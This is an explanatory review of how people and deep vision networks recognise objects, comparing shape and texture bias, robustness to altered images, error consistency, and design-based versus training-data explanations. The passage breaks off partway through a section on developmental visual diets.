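# Abstract category knowledge and robust object recognition in deep vision models

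## Recognising categories and comparing models with people

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing is in view. People do it quickly and usually without effort. Artificial neural networks are programs that can learn from labelled photographs to name the object in a new one. They have done this well since 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat all earlier programs on a standard test. Psychologists and computer scientists compare people and networks by altering pictures in ways that leave the object nameable and counting how many answers are still correct. Robustness is how much of an observer's accuracy remains after such a change, whether the observer is a person or a network.

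Pictures of the same cat can have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. A colour photograph shows fur, whiskers, green eyes and the sofa underneath. A silhouette shows only a black shape with two points at the top and a tail, and a pencil sketch replaces every surface with a few lines. A photograph from directly above keeps the fur but hides the legs and rounds the outline. For all four to count as pictures of a cat, something else has to stay constant, and the obvious candidate is the body itself, a certain set of parts in a certain arrangement. The silhouette and the sketch show much of that arrangement directly, but the overhead view does not, so a viewer has to know roughly how a cat is built in three dimensions to connect it with the other pictures.

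### Levels of category

A Siamese cat can correctly be called an animal, a cat or a Siamese, but most people would say "cat". In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level the basic level. Superordinate categories such as "animal" or "furniture" are broader, and subordinate ones such as "kitchen chair" are narrower. They argued that these divisions are not arbitrary, because attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Basic categories are the broadest ones whose members still share many attributes. When students listed what they knew about various things, they listed very little for "vehicle" or "tool", far more for "car" or "hammer", and only a little extra for narrower kinds.

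Shape followed the same pattern. Rosch and her colleagues traced the outlines of photographed objects, which people could name from the outlines more than 90% of the time. They then drew new outlines midway between two of the originals. When both originals belonged to one basic category, such as chairs, students named it correctly 78% of the time. When the originals were different kinds of furniture or different kinds of animal, students did no better than chance at naming the superordinate category, unless one of the two objects was still recognisable. Chairs therefore seem to have an average shape that furniture as a whole lacks. All the outlines came from standard views, with animals and vehicles seen from the side and furniture from the front, so the result may not apply to unusual views, such as a cat seen from above.

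Another of their experiments bears more directly on recognition in poor conditions. Eighty students saw a card for 200 milliseconds through a screen of coloured blotches and had to say which side of the card held a picture of an object. Students given no advance information were right 81% of the time. Those who first heard the object's basic name ("chair") were right 90% of the time. They had never seen that particular picture, so their general knowledge of what chairs look like helped them find it. Students who heard the superordinate name ("furniture") were right 69% of the time, which did not differ reliably from the group that heard nothing.

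The basic level can change. For the students in these studies, "bird", "fish" and "tree" behaved like basic categories, although the researchers had expected "sparrow" or "oak" to do so. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts use subordinate names as often as basic ones within their own field, and categorise just as fast at the subordinate level as at the basic level.

Abstract category knowledge here means what someone knows about a kind of thing apart from any one appearance. It includes knowledge organised by parts (a cat has a tail) and knowledge organised by kinds (a cat is an animal), a distinction Tversky and Hemenway (1984) drew in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*. Re-sorting the attributes from the 1976 study, they found that parts made up 20% of what people attributed to superordinate categories of everyday objects, compared with 64% at the basic level. They took this to be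 why the basic level is special, because parts largely determine an object's shape and also indicate how to use it. A handle, for example, is both a long thin piece and the place to grip.

Knowing an object's form is different from knowing how its kind relates to other kinds. A dolphin, for example, is shaped roughly like a fish but is a mammal. Silhouettes test knowledge of form. Knowledge of how kinds are related lets a viewer judge that a cat is closer in kind to a dog than to a truck, and infer that it breathes and eats even if the picture doesn't show this. It is much less obvious that this second kind of knowledge helps a viewer recognise a cat in fog.

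### How a network gets from an image to a name

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The network then does arithmetic on those numbers using adjustable values called weights.

A convolutional network (CNN) begins with small filters, which are grids of weights measuring, for example, three pixels by three. The program places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and stores the sum of the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats these steps until it has covered the whole image. The result is a map with high values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern, perhaps a vertical edge. The first layer has dozens of filters, each of which produces its own map. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and so responds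 to combinations of edges. Because the maps also shrink from stage to stage, each later value depends on a larger part of the image. Near the end, many CNNs average each map into one number, reducing the whole image to a list of about two thousand numbers, for instance. Averaging discards the location of each pattern, except for any information about position that earlier layers have built into the pattern itself.

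A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. The patches are typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel-square image yields 196 of them. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. In every layer, it updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the others, computing the weights for each image from how well the lists match. Information from a patch showing an animal's ear can therefore reach the patch showing its tail in the first layer, whereas a CNN combines distant regions only after several layers.

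Both designs usually end with a classification head, a layer that computes a score for each category from the list of numbers that describes the image. A standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the answer. During training, the program compares its answer with the photograph's label and slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct label more probable. It repeats this many times across the whole collection.

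A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images together with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, a second does the same for text, and training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and those for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a new image, the experimenter writes a short text for each permitted answer, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the text whose list is closest to the image's. This is a zero-shot test because it needs no classification head and no extra training on the categories. In general chat models that accept images, the numbers describing the image instead go into a language model along with the typed question, and the model generates its answer as text.

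### ImageNet and changed images

Most of the CNNs and ViTs in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them very narrow, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Researchers normally report accuracy on ImageNet photographs that were not used in training but are similar to those that were. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) describe these photographs as showing objects in stereotyped positions, with little in front of them, often against a typical background, and sometimes with the wrong label. A network can score higher by using any regularity that the training and test photographs share. For example, if cows nearly always stand on grass in both sets, a network can rely on grass to identify cows without losing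 accuracy on the test.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model learned from and the images it has to name. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if images of its kind are absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Older CNNs that named about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly managed only about 30% on ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household things in odd positions and rooms. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN called ResNet-50 on pictures covered in one kind of visual noise, and it did better than people on new pictures with the same noise. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) did no better than chance on pictures with uniform noise, a mild grey graininess that looks much the same to people.

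Those results apply to the networks of their time. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on distorted images and found that the best models had overtaken people on most of the images. In Kul and Wills's experiment, the vision-language model CoCa did about as well on 600 ObjectNet photographs in ten categories as people who saw each one for 200 milliseconds. Judging how a model handles a particular change requires testing both the model and people on images with that change, because people also make many mistakes on heavily altered images.

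### One trial of the usual experiment

The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues shows how researchers collect the human scores. A participant sits in a dark chamber with the chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from a screen. A small square appears in the centre for 300 milliseconds to hold the gaze. An image about six centimetres wide replaces it for 200 milliseconds. A patch of noise then covers the same spot for another 200. Finally sixteen icons appear, and the participant has a second and a half to click on one, guessing if need be:

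- airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck
- bear, bird, cat, dog, elephant
- bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven

The whole trial takes 2.2 seconds, and a session of 1,280 trials takes about 47 minutes. A missing click, which happened on roughly 2% of trials, counts as an error.

The noise patch, or mask, appears straight after the image to interfere with recurrent processing, in which the brain feeds later results back into earlier stages. People benefit from this processing when they can go on examining a picture, but the networks under test are feedforward, meaning that they compute their answer in a single pass from input to output. According to the 2018 study, the mask reduces feedback as far as an experiment of this kind can, but does not eliminate it. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) uses a mask for the same reason, with images on screen for 300 milliseconds.

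The human scores from such experiments therefore measure recognition after a brief glimpse. Kul and Wills, whose participants chose among ten categories, recorded 92% correct after 200 milliseconds and 86% after 50, and they point out that even the higher score is not an upper limit on human accuracy. A model that "exceeds human accuracy" on these tests is more accurate than people who saw each image only briefly.

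The sixteen answers are basic-level categories because, as Geirhos and colleagues note in their 2021 study, most people do not know the names of a hundred dog breeds. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, none of which is simply "dog". The researchers therefore use WordNet, a database that records which nouns name subcategories of others, to assign 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories to one of the sixteen. They ignore the rest.

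The 2018 study added up the probabilities within each group, while the later studies averaged them. The choice can change the answer. Suppose a network gives 0.003 to each of a hundred dog breeds and 0.10 to each of two kinds of elephant. Adding gives 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for elephant, so the answer is "dog". Averaging gives 0.003 and 0.10, so the answer is "elephant". Adding favours "dog" because ImageNet has so many dog categories. Averaging is better founded, because it follows from treating the sixteen answers as equally likely in advance, which matches an experiment that shows equally many pictures of each.

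Kul and Wills instead replaced the 1,000-way head of their CNNs and ViTs with a new one trained for just the categories in their experiment. The 2021 study deliberately avoided this because every decision about the extra training could bias the result. This is hardly a problem with models like CLIP or CoCa, because the experimenter can supply the permitted answers as text.

### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same images

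Accuracy counts mistakes without regard to where they fall. Two observers who each miss 20 images out of 100 may have missed the same 20 or entirely different ones, and in the second case it is hard to believe that they recognise things in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this, error consistency, written κ (kappa). They adapted it from a statistic that social scientists apply to questionnaires:

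κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach by chance if their errors were independent. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two observers each name 80 of 100 images correctly, then by chance alone both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 images, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. They then share 8 failures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they failed on the same 20 images, 0 if their failures overlapped only as much as expected by chance, and −0.25 if they had no failures in common.

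Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more intuitive interpretation of κ. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. For example, a κ of 0.25 corresponds to copying a quarter of the responses.

The measure counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two observers who call a cat "dog" and "truck" are treated as agreeing. It also depends heavily on accuracy. In the 2020 study, people named 75% of silhouettes correctly and sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 54%. With accuracies that far apart, κ cannot rise above about 0.56, however similar the errors are. If one observer makes no mistakes, κ is zero whatever the other does, and if neither makes any, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues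 therefore recommend images hard enough that people get about half of them wrong. They also found the estimates very noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, so a κ of 0.25 from 100 images would be weak evidence of how consistent two observers' errors are.

Even a reliable, high κ would not show how an observer arrives at its answers, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but use different steps.

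### Four explanations

In 2021, people still agreed with one another more than with the models about which images were hard, even where the accuracy gap had closed. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the differences between models and people, and more than one may be true.

One explanation for the gap between models and people is that the networks' design favours local features, such as a patch of fur, over global shape, so they lean towards texture when the two conflict. Another is that training images show objects in such uniform poses and settings that networks come to depend on cues that disappear when the picture changes. A third is that models do not organise categories as people do. Supporters of this explanation can cite *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which reports that better recognition has not reliably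 brought closer agreement with people's judgements of similarity. The last is that the tests exaggerate the gap because of unequal conditions, ill-matched answer formats or noisy measures.

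## The view that network design favours local features

On this view, CNNs rely on fur, feathers and short stretches of edge because of how they compute, and training them on more photographs would not change that. Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip argues for this view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Kayyam attributes this reliance to two ordinary components of a CNN, its small filters and its pooling.

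With filters three pixels wide, a value in the nth layer depends on a square of the image only 2n + 1 pixels wide, so a network would need about a hundred layers before any single value depended on both ends of an animal 200 pixels long. Pooling reduces the number of layers needed by shrinking the maps. It replaces each small block of values, often two by two, with one number, usually their largest or average, so the next filter covers a stretch of the image twice as wide. Many CNNs halve the width five times, which reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of seven by seven cells.

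After pooling, the remaining number shows that an edge was somewhere in the block, but not its exact position. This is often useful, because a cat shifted a few pixels to the left is still a cat. But a shape consists of the relative positions of its parts, and Kayyam argues that pooling discards those too.

Local patterns may also be easier to learn. One small filter can detect an animal's fur at hundreds of places in a photograph, but the animal's outline appears only once and takes many filters over several layers to represent. Once the network can classify the training images correctly by fur, little error remains, so training hardly adjusts the weights that could have captured the outline.

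Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested how well a network can classify images from local features alone. They built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each value depends only on a small square of the image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report that a BagNet restricted to squares nine pixels wide had the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses for 70% of photographs. The figure was 86% with 33-pixel squares and 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. A BagNet cannot compare the position of a head with that of a tail, so its scores do not depend on global shape. They also show that global shape is rarely needed to classify ImageNet photographs, which is equally consistent with the rival explanation based on training images.

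### Scrambled silhouettes

In 2016 the evidence seemed to contradict the view that network design favours local features. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained only on photographs could account for people's judgements of shape. The networks also named about 40% of objects from black silhouettes.

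Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether convolutional networks had learned whole shapes or only pieces of outline. They showed AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19 pictures that people name easily. Neither network's first answer was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". It did better on 40 black silhouettes, with the right name among its top five answers for 20 of them. When the researchers reduced those silhouettes to outlines, the number fell to three. A silhouette and its outline have the same contour, so a network that had extracted the whole shape should recognise both.

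The team then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had named correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they cut up each figure and rearranged the pieces, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall form. Ten people named 28% of these after seeing them for one second, and 37% with no time limit. (The body of the paper gives 23% for the one-second test, but its scores for the six objects average 28%, the figure in the abstract.) VGG-19 still had the right name among its top five labels for five of the six objects.

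In the other version, the researchers kept the overall form but gave it a sawtooth contour. Ten other people named 92% of these after one second. The right name was never among VGG-19's top five guesses. Its guesses included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, probably because a jagged edge resembles curly fur.

The results for people and the network are completely reversed, but they come from six pictures and one network. Scrambling did have some effect on VGG-19, which gave the right name a probability that was on average 2.26 times as high for the intact figures as for the scrambled ones. A network might also fail on a black figure with saw teeth simply because ImageNet contains nothing like it. Baker and his colleagues suspected that CNNs could not learn to classify by global shape even from specially chosen images, but they left the question open.

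In a 2020 study described in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023), Baker's group retrained ImageNet networks to tell circles from squares and then showed them large circles made up of small corner-shaped pieces. The networks classified these as squares. After training on figures with more varied pieces, such as crosses and tildes, they classified according to the large figure. But they treated broken figures the same as whole ones, and their classifications were close to random when the pieces were short lines at random angles. Baker's group concluded that the networks had learned to detect whether the contour kept one direction or turned gradually, which is still a local feature, though on a slightly larger scale.

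### Shape against texture

Geirhos and his co-authors wanted test images that kept the visual richness of photographs while shape and texture pointed to different categories. They made them by style transfer, a technique that gives one image the surface of another. Suppose the two sources are a photograph of a cat on a white background and a close-up of elephant skin. A program passes both through an already trained CNN. From the cat it keeps the responses of a later layer, which still depend on where things are. From the elephant skin it keeps, for several layers, a table of how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

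G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The sum runs over every position, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its later-layer responses are close to the cat's and its G tables are close to the elephant skin's. The final image shows a cat with an elephant's wrinkles, which also cover the background.

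The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 objects and 48 textures, with five images for every pairing of the sixteen shape categories with the sixteen texture categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had named correctly. Ten people saw the images in the usual brief-glimpse procedure, with instructions that no answer was right or wrong. After setting aside images whose shape and texture belonged to the same category, the researchers calculated

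shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. By 2026 this had become the standard benchmark for such preferences, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

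Another ten people, whom the researchers told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still leaned substantially towards shape.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. When Wolff and Wolff repeated the test with ResNet-50 in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the network's answer matched shape or texture on 65.8% of images, with a shape bias of 21.4%. Out of every 100 images, then, it named about 14 by shape and 52 by texture, and gave some other answer for 34. Blanking out the textured background raised the shape bias to 66.3%, so the original score partly reflects how the images were composed. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time, and concluded in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. This contradicts the claim about texture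 but not the broader view that network design favours local features, because a short piece of outline is also a local feature.

Geirhos and colleagues themselves wrote that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their evidence was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its architecture was the same as before, but its shape bias was 81%.

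### More shape answers without whole shapes

A network can give more shape answers and still be using only pieces of outline. In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested for this by cutting animal silhouettes in two across the middle, flipping each upper half from left to right and rejoining the halves. Each "Frankenstein" animal keeps nearly all the local features of the original, but its parts are wrongly arranged. In York University's *Study even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), Elder said the networks lacked configural shape perception, or sensitivity to how the parts fit together.

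People recognised fewer of the Frankenstein animals than of the originals, but the networks did equally well on both. Jarvers and Neumann report that this held for every architecture they tested, including a ResNet trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures, vision transformers, and CORnet, a recurrent network modelled on the brain. They also moved the two halves apart, which lowered the scores of people and networks alike. This is weaker evidence about arrangement, because separating the halves adds a new local feature, the straight edge of the cut. Supporters of the design view can best answer the 81% figure with the Frankenstein result, because the retrained ResNet had learned to prefer shape without becoming sensitive to the arrangement of parts. Like the 2018 experiments, though, the Frankenstein test used silhouettes, and networks might be able to use arrangement in photographs even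 if they can't in silhouettes.

In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) altered 3,925 ImageNet photographs instead of using silhouettes. They measured how similar a network's internal responses stayed when a photograph was shifted, rotated or resized, then subtracted how similar the responses stayed when the photograph was cut into squares and the squares were shuffled. An ideal network would score 1 on this index. Training on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.214 to 0.814, but raised its index score only from 0.242 to 0.250. All 92 models in the study had low or modest scores, including the vision transformers. The index is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to arrangement because a network also loses points for responding differently to a rotated photograph.

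### Kayyam's experiment

Photographs cannot easily show whether a network prefers texture or merely finds it more informative, because fur may predict "cat" better than the outline does. Kayyam therefore drew images, 28 pixels square, in which both cues were perfectly informative. Each contained one figure of random size in a random place. Every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could learn the task from shape alone or from texture alone. He used 5,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing, under four conditions:

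| Condition | Test images |
|---|---|
| Shape and texture | Striped squares and dotted circles, as in training |
| Cue conflict | Dotted squares and striped circles |
| Texture only | Stripes or dots over the whole image |
| Shape only | Squares and circles without their textures |

Kayyam compared four small networks: an ordinary CNN, a ViT, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a sparse CNN. An MLP has no filters and connects every value in one layer to every value in the next. In a sparse CNN, only a small share of the units can be active at once. He trained each network from scratch for ten passes through the training images and averaged the results of ten runs. He left out the usual random cropping and recolouring of training images so that any preference would come from the architecture.

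All four networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When the cues conflicted, accuracy fell sharply because the networks relied on texture, even though shape had been equally reliable throughout training. They were also more accurate on texture-only images than on shape-only ones. Kayyam found the same pattern with textured versions of two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing).

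The sparse CNN was a partial exception. On the squares and circles, it identified shape correctly substantially more often than the ordinary CNN, both when shape conflicted with local features and when shape was the only cue, and it lost no accuracy on normal images. Kayyam takes this as proof that changing a network's structure can shift it towards shape without new data. But sparsity did not help on the textured digits and clothing, and he accepts that suppressing local responses is different from building a representation of the whole. The 2024 study by Doshi and colleagues supports this distinction. In the larger sparse networks they tested, sparsity raised shape bias by 0.468 but lowered the configural index by 0.05.

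### From small figures to large models

Kayyam concludes that texture bias is a structural property of CNNs that more data or altered images will not remove. His experiment supports the narrower claim that several small networks rely more on the textures he tested than on the shapes when either is enough to classify an image.

The MLP result is a problem for the broader claim. The MLP has neither small filters nor pooling, and Kayyam himself notes that any reliance on texture in such a network has to come from the data. Yet it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the cause there. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than squares and circles in images of this kind.

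Wolff and Wolff ran a similar experiment but controlled how many pixels each cue occupied. They combined ten features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) in pairs, trained a ResNet-18 to name the pairs, then tested it on new combinations in which the features pointed to different answers. The network was biased towards whichever features covered more pixels, and the bias reversed when they swapped the sizes of the large and small features. They found no general bias towards texture, shape or colour when the features were the same size. This matters for Kayyam's figures because a texture fills a surface and so covers more pixels than the contour around it. A circle 16 pixels across has about 200 pixels inside it and only about 50 along its edge.

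His shape-only condition is also a weak test of global shape, since a square has corners and a circle has none. A network could score well by detecting a single corner, much as the networks in the 2020 study did. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* argues against his opponents in its abstract that apparent shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. By the same reasoning, his experiment mostly compares one local feature with another.

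A network that prefers texture may still be able to learn shape. Kayyam's networks never had to learn shape, because texture already gave a perfect score. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained CNNs on images whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Among models trained on ImageNet, architecture had a small but significant effect on texture bias, though every architecture they tested favoured texture most of the time. The ease with which CNNs learned shape is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolution makes texture much easier to learn, although "shape" in these images again includes local pieces of outline.

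Studies of faces provide better evidence on arrangement. A face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright, but almost normal when the whole picture is inverted. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) tested three VGG-16 networks for this effect by measuring whether their responses to normal and altered faces differed more when the faces were upright than when they were inverted. The effect was strong in a network trained to recognise faces, weak in one trained on ImageNet, where it disappeared before the last layer, and absent in an untrained network. All three had similar filters and pooling, so the difference came from training. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) also reports that CNNs trained on faces respond to the placement of the features,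 but notes that the layout inside a face differs from the outline of an object.

Jacob and colleagues also tested for the global advantage effect, in which people notice a change in a large figure more readily than a change in the small figures that form it. The untrained VGG-16 showed the effect, but the ImageNet-trained one did not. Training seems to have removed a sensitivity that the network's design allowed. This is weaker evidence than the results with faces, because the untrained network barely distinguished between images. Its responses to any two photographs had a correlation of 0.98.

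These experiments suggest that the design of a CNN makes local solutions easy to find, and that training on ImageNet rarely forces the network to learn anything else. They count against the stronger claim that filters and pooling prevent a CNN from using spatial relations. Replacing convolution does not solve the problem by itself. Among the 86 models in *When Models See Wholes*, ViTs trained with language or without labels were sensitive to arrangement, while ViTs and CNNs trained on category labels were not.

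### Proposed changes of design

Kayyam proposes three kinds of architecture, none of which was among the four he trained. One is the equivariant network. Convolution already makes a network's internal maps shift when the image shifts, and equivariant networks extend this to other changes, such as rotation, so that the maps rotate predictably with the image. This would help with the poor tolerance of rotation that Doshi and colleagues found, but not obviously with the other weakness they found, too much tolerance of scrambling.

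Part-based networks are a more direct response to scrambling. In a capsule network, each group of units represents a part with its position and angle, and predicts where the whole object should be. The network detects the object when these predictions agree. An ear and a tail in the wrong places would produce conflicting predictions even if each looked normal.

His remaining proposal is recurrent connections, which could let evidence about the whole figure alter how earlier layers treat its pieces. They might also help with contour integration, the joining of separate edge fragments into one outline. Most of the more than 1,000 models in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) did poorly at this. So far the results for recurrence are mixed. Jarvers and Neumann found that plain feedforward CNNs could not integrate shape globally, while recurrent networks were weakly sensitive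 to global shape in their middle layers but lost that sensitivity in later ones. Residual networks, which are feedforward but have shortcuts that carry information past some layers, showed the same pattern. CORnet, which is also recurrent, scored as well on Baker and Elder's Frankenstein animals as on intact ones.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, September 2026) made a more modest change, adding a branch to ResNet-50 that penalises the network for extracting local texture. Texture bias fell from 55.11% to 29.73%, lower than that of a standard ViT, without any altered training images. The penalty applies during training, however, so the improvement does not come from structure alone. The measure was again cue conflict, on which a network can score well by recognising pieces of outline.

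## The view that training images cause brittleness

On this view, networks rely on fur because it helps them classify their training photographs, and filters and pooling matter much less. Training on ImageNet may even penalise attention to shape, because its many dog breeds have similar bodies and must be told apart partly by their coats. If this view is right, the same architecture should learn more robust features from other photographs, or from the same ones altered or shown in a different order.

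Training on the repainted version of ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, which shows that training images can have a large effect. But people don't learn to see from repainted photographs, so the view is more convincing if ordinary variation in images has a similar effect.

### Altering the same photographs

Standard ImageNet training takes a random crop of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. The crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so it can easily show an animal's fur without its outline. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used centre crops instead. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, with gains of just under five points in two other CNNs.

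They then distorted the colours of half the training images, and added blur and noise in the same way. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
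| Crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations more frequent | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The fall in ImageNet accuracy is expected if texture is useful for naming ImageNet photographs. Over the last four rows, accuracy on sketches hardly changed while shape bias rose by 26 points, so a stronger preference for shape did not improve recognition of sketches.

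Hermann and colleagues tested whether the standard networks failed to represent shape or represented it without using it. They fitted linear decoders, which are simple classifiers, to the networks' internal activity. A decoder using AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Shape was harder to decode from the layers that produce the answer. AlexNet therefore represented considerable information about shape but lost much of it before producing an ImageNet label. Some of this may be information only about pieces of outline.

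The dog breeds were only part of the explanation. A ResNet-50 trained without category labels, to predict how far each photograph had been rotated, had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with labels. Another label-free method gave only 14.4%. A third, SimCLR, gave 37.0%, but training with labels on images altered in the same way gave 40.4%, so the alterations seem to have mattered more than the absence of labels.

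### More photographs

In a 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. They chose models that differed in architecture, training method and number of training images, which ranged from about one million to about one billion. The number of training images had the largest effect on robustness. Standard CNNs trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on one million. Architecture also had a smaller effect, with transformers doing better than standard CNNs when both were trained on one million images.

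People remained more accurate than the models on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. All five remove fine surface detail or make it misleading, so even the models trained on the most data were weakest on images where texture could not help.

CLIP's results are hard to explain by training images alone. The version built on a vision transformer came close to people on every measure in the study, but the version built on ResNet-50 did very badly on the altered pictures. Better labels did not explain CLIP's success either. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images relabelled with CLIP's answers was no more robust than one trained on the original labels.

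Their best evidence for the importance of training images comes from error consistency (κ), which measures how far two observers fail on the same pictures. They compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a different architecture trained on the same photographs, and then with the same architecture trained on repainted ones:

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted styles | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
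|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training images altered the errors far more than changing the architecture did, except on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. But a restrictive enough architecture does change the errors. On silhouettes, BagNet-9, which cannot relate distant parts of an image, had a κ of only 0.14 with ResNet-50, whereas a vision transformer had 0.68.

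*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a record shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, which was trained on four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, compared with 96% for people. ViT-22B was the largest vision transformer of its time and was also trained on one of the largest image collections, so the score cannot show whether model size or training data mattered. Collections of that size may also contain pictures much like the test images, which would make the test less novel than it looks.

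A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee robustness. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s trained on images with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes, a method known as adversarial training. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias but performed worse on randomly degraded images. Rotating images by 90 degrees halved the networks' accuracy.

### A developmental visual diet

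Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their sight takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network benefits from the same start. They collected measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and fitted curves for acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. At each pass through the training images, the program gives the network an age in months, reads the three values for that age from the curves, and degrades every training image to match, but the test images are always sharp.

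For acuity, the program blurs the image by an amount

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

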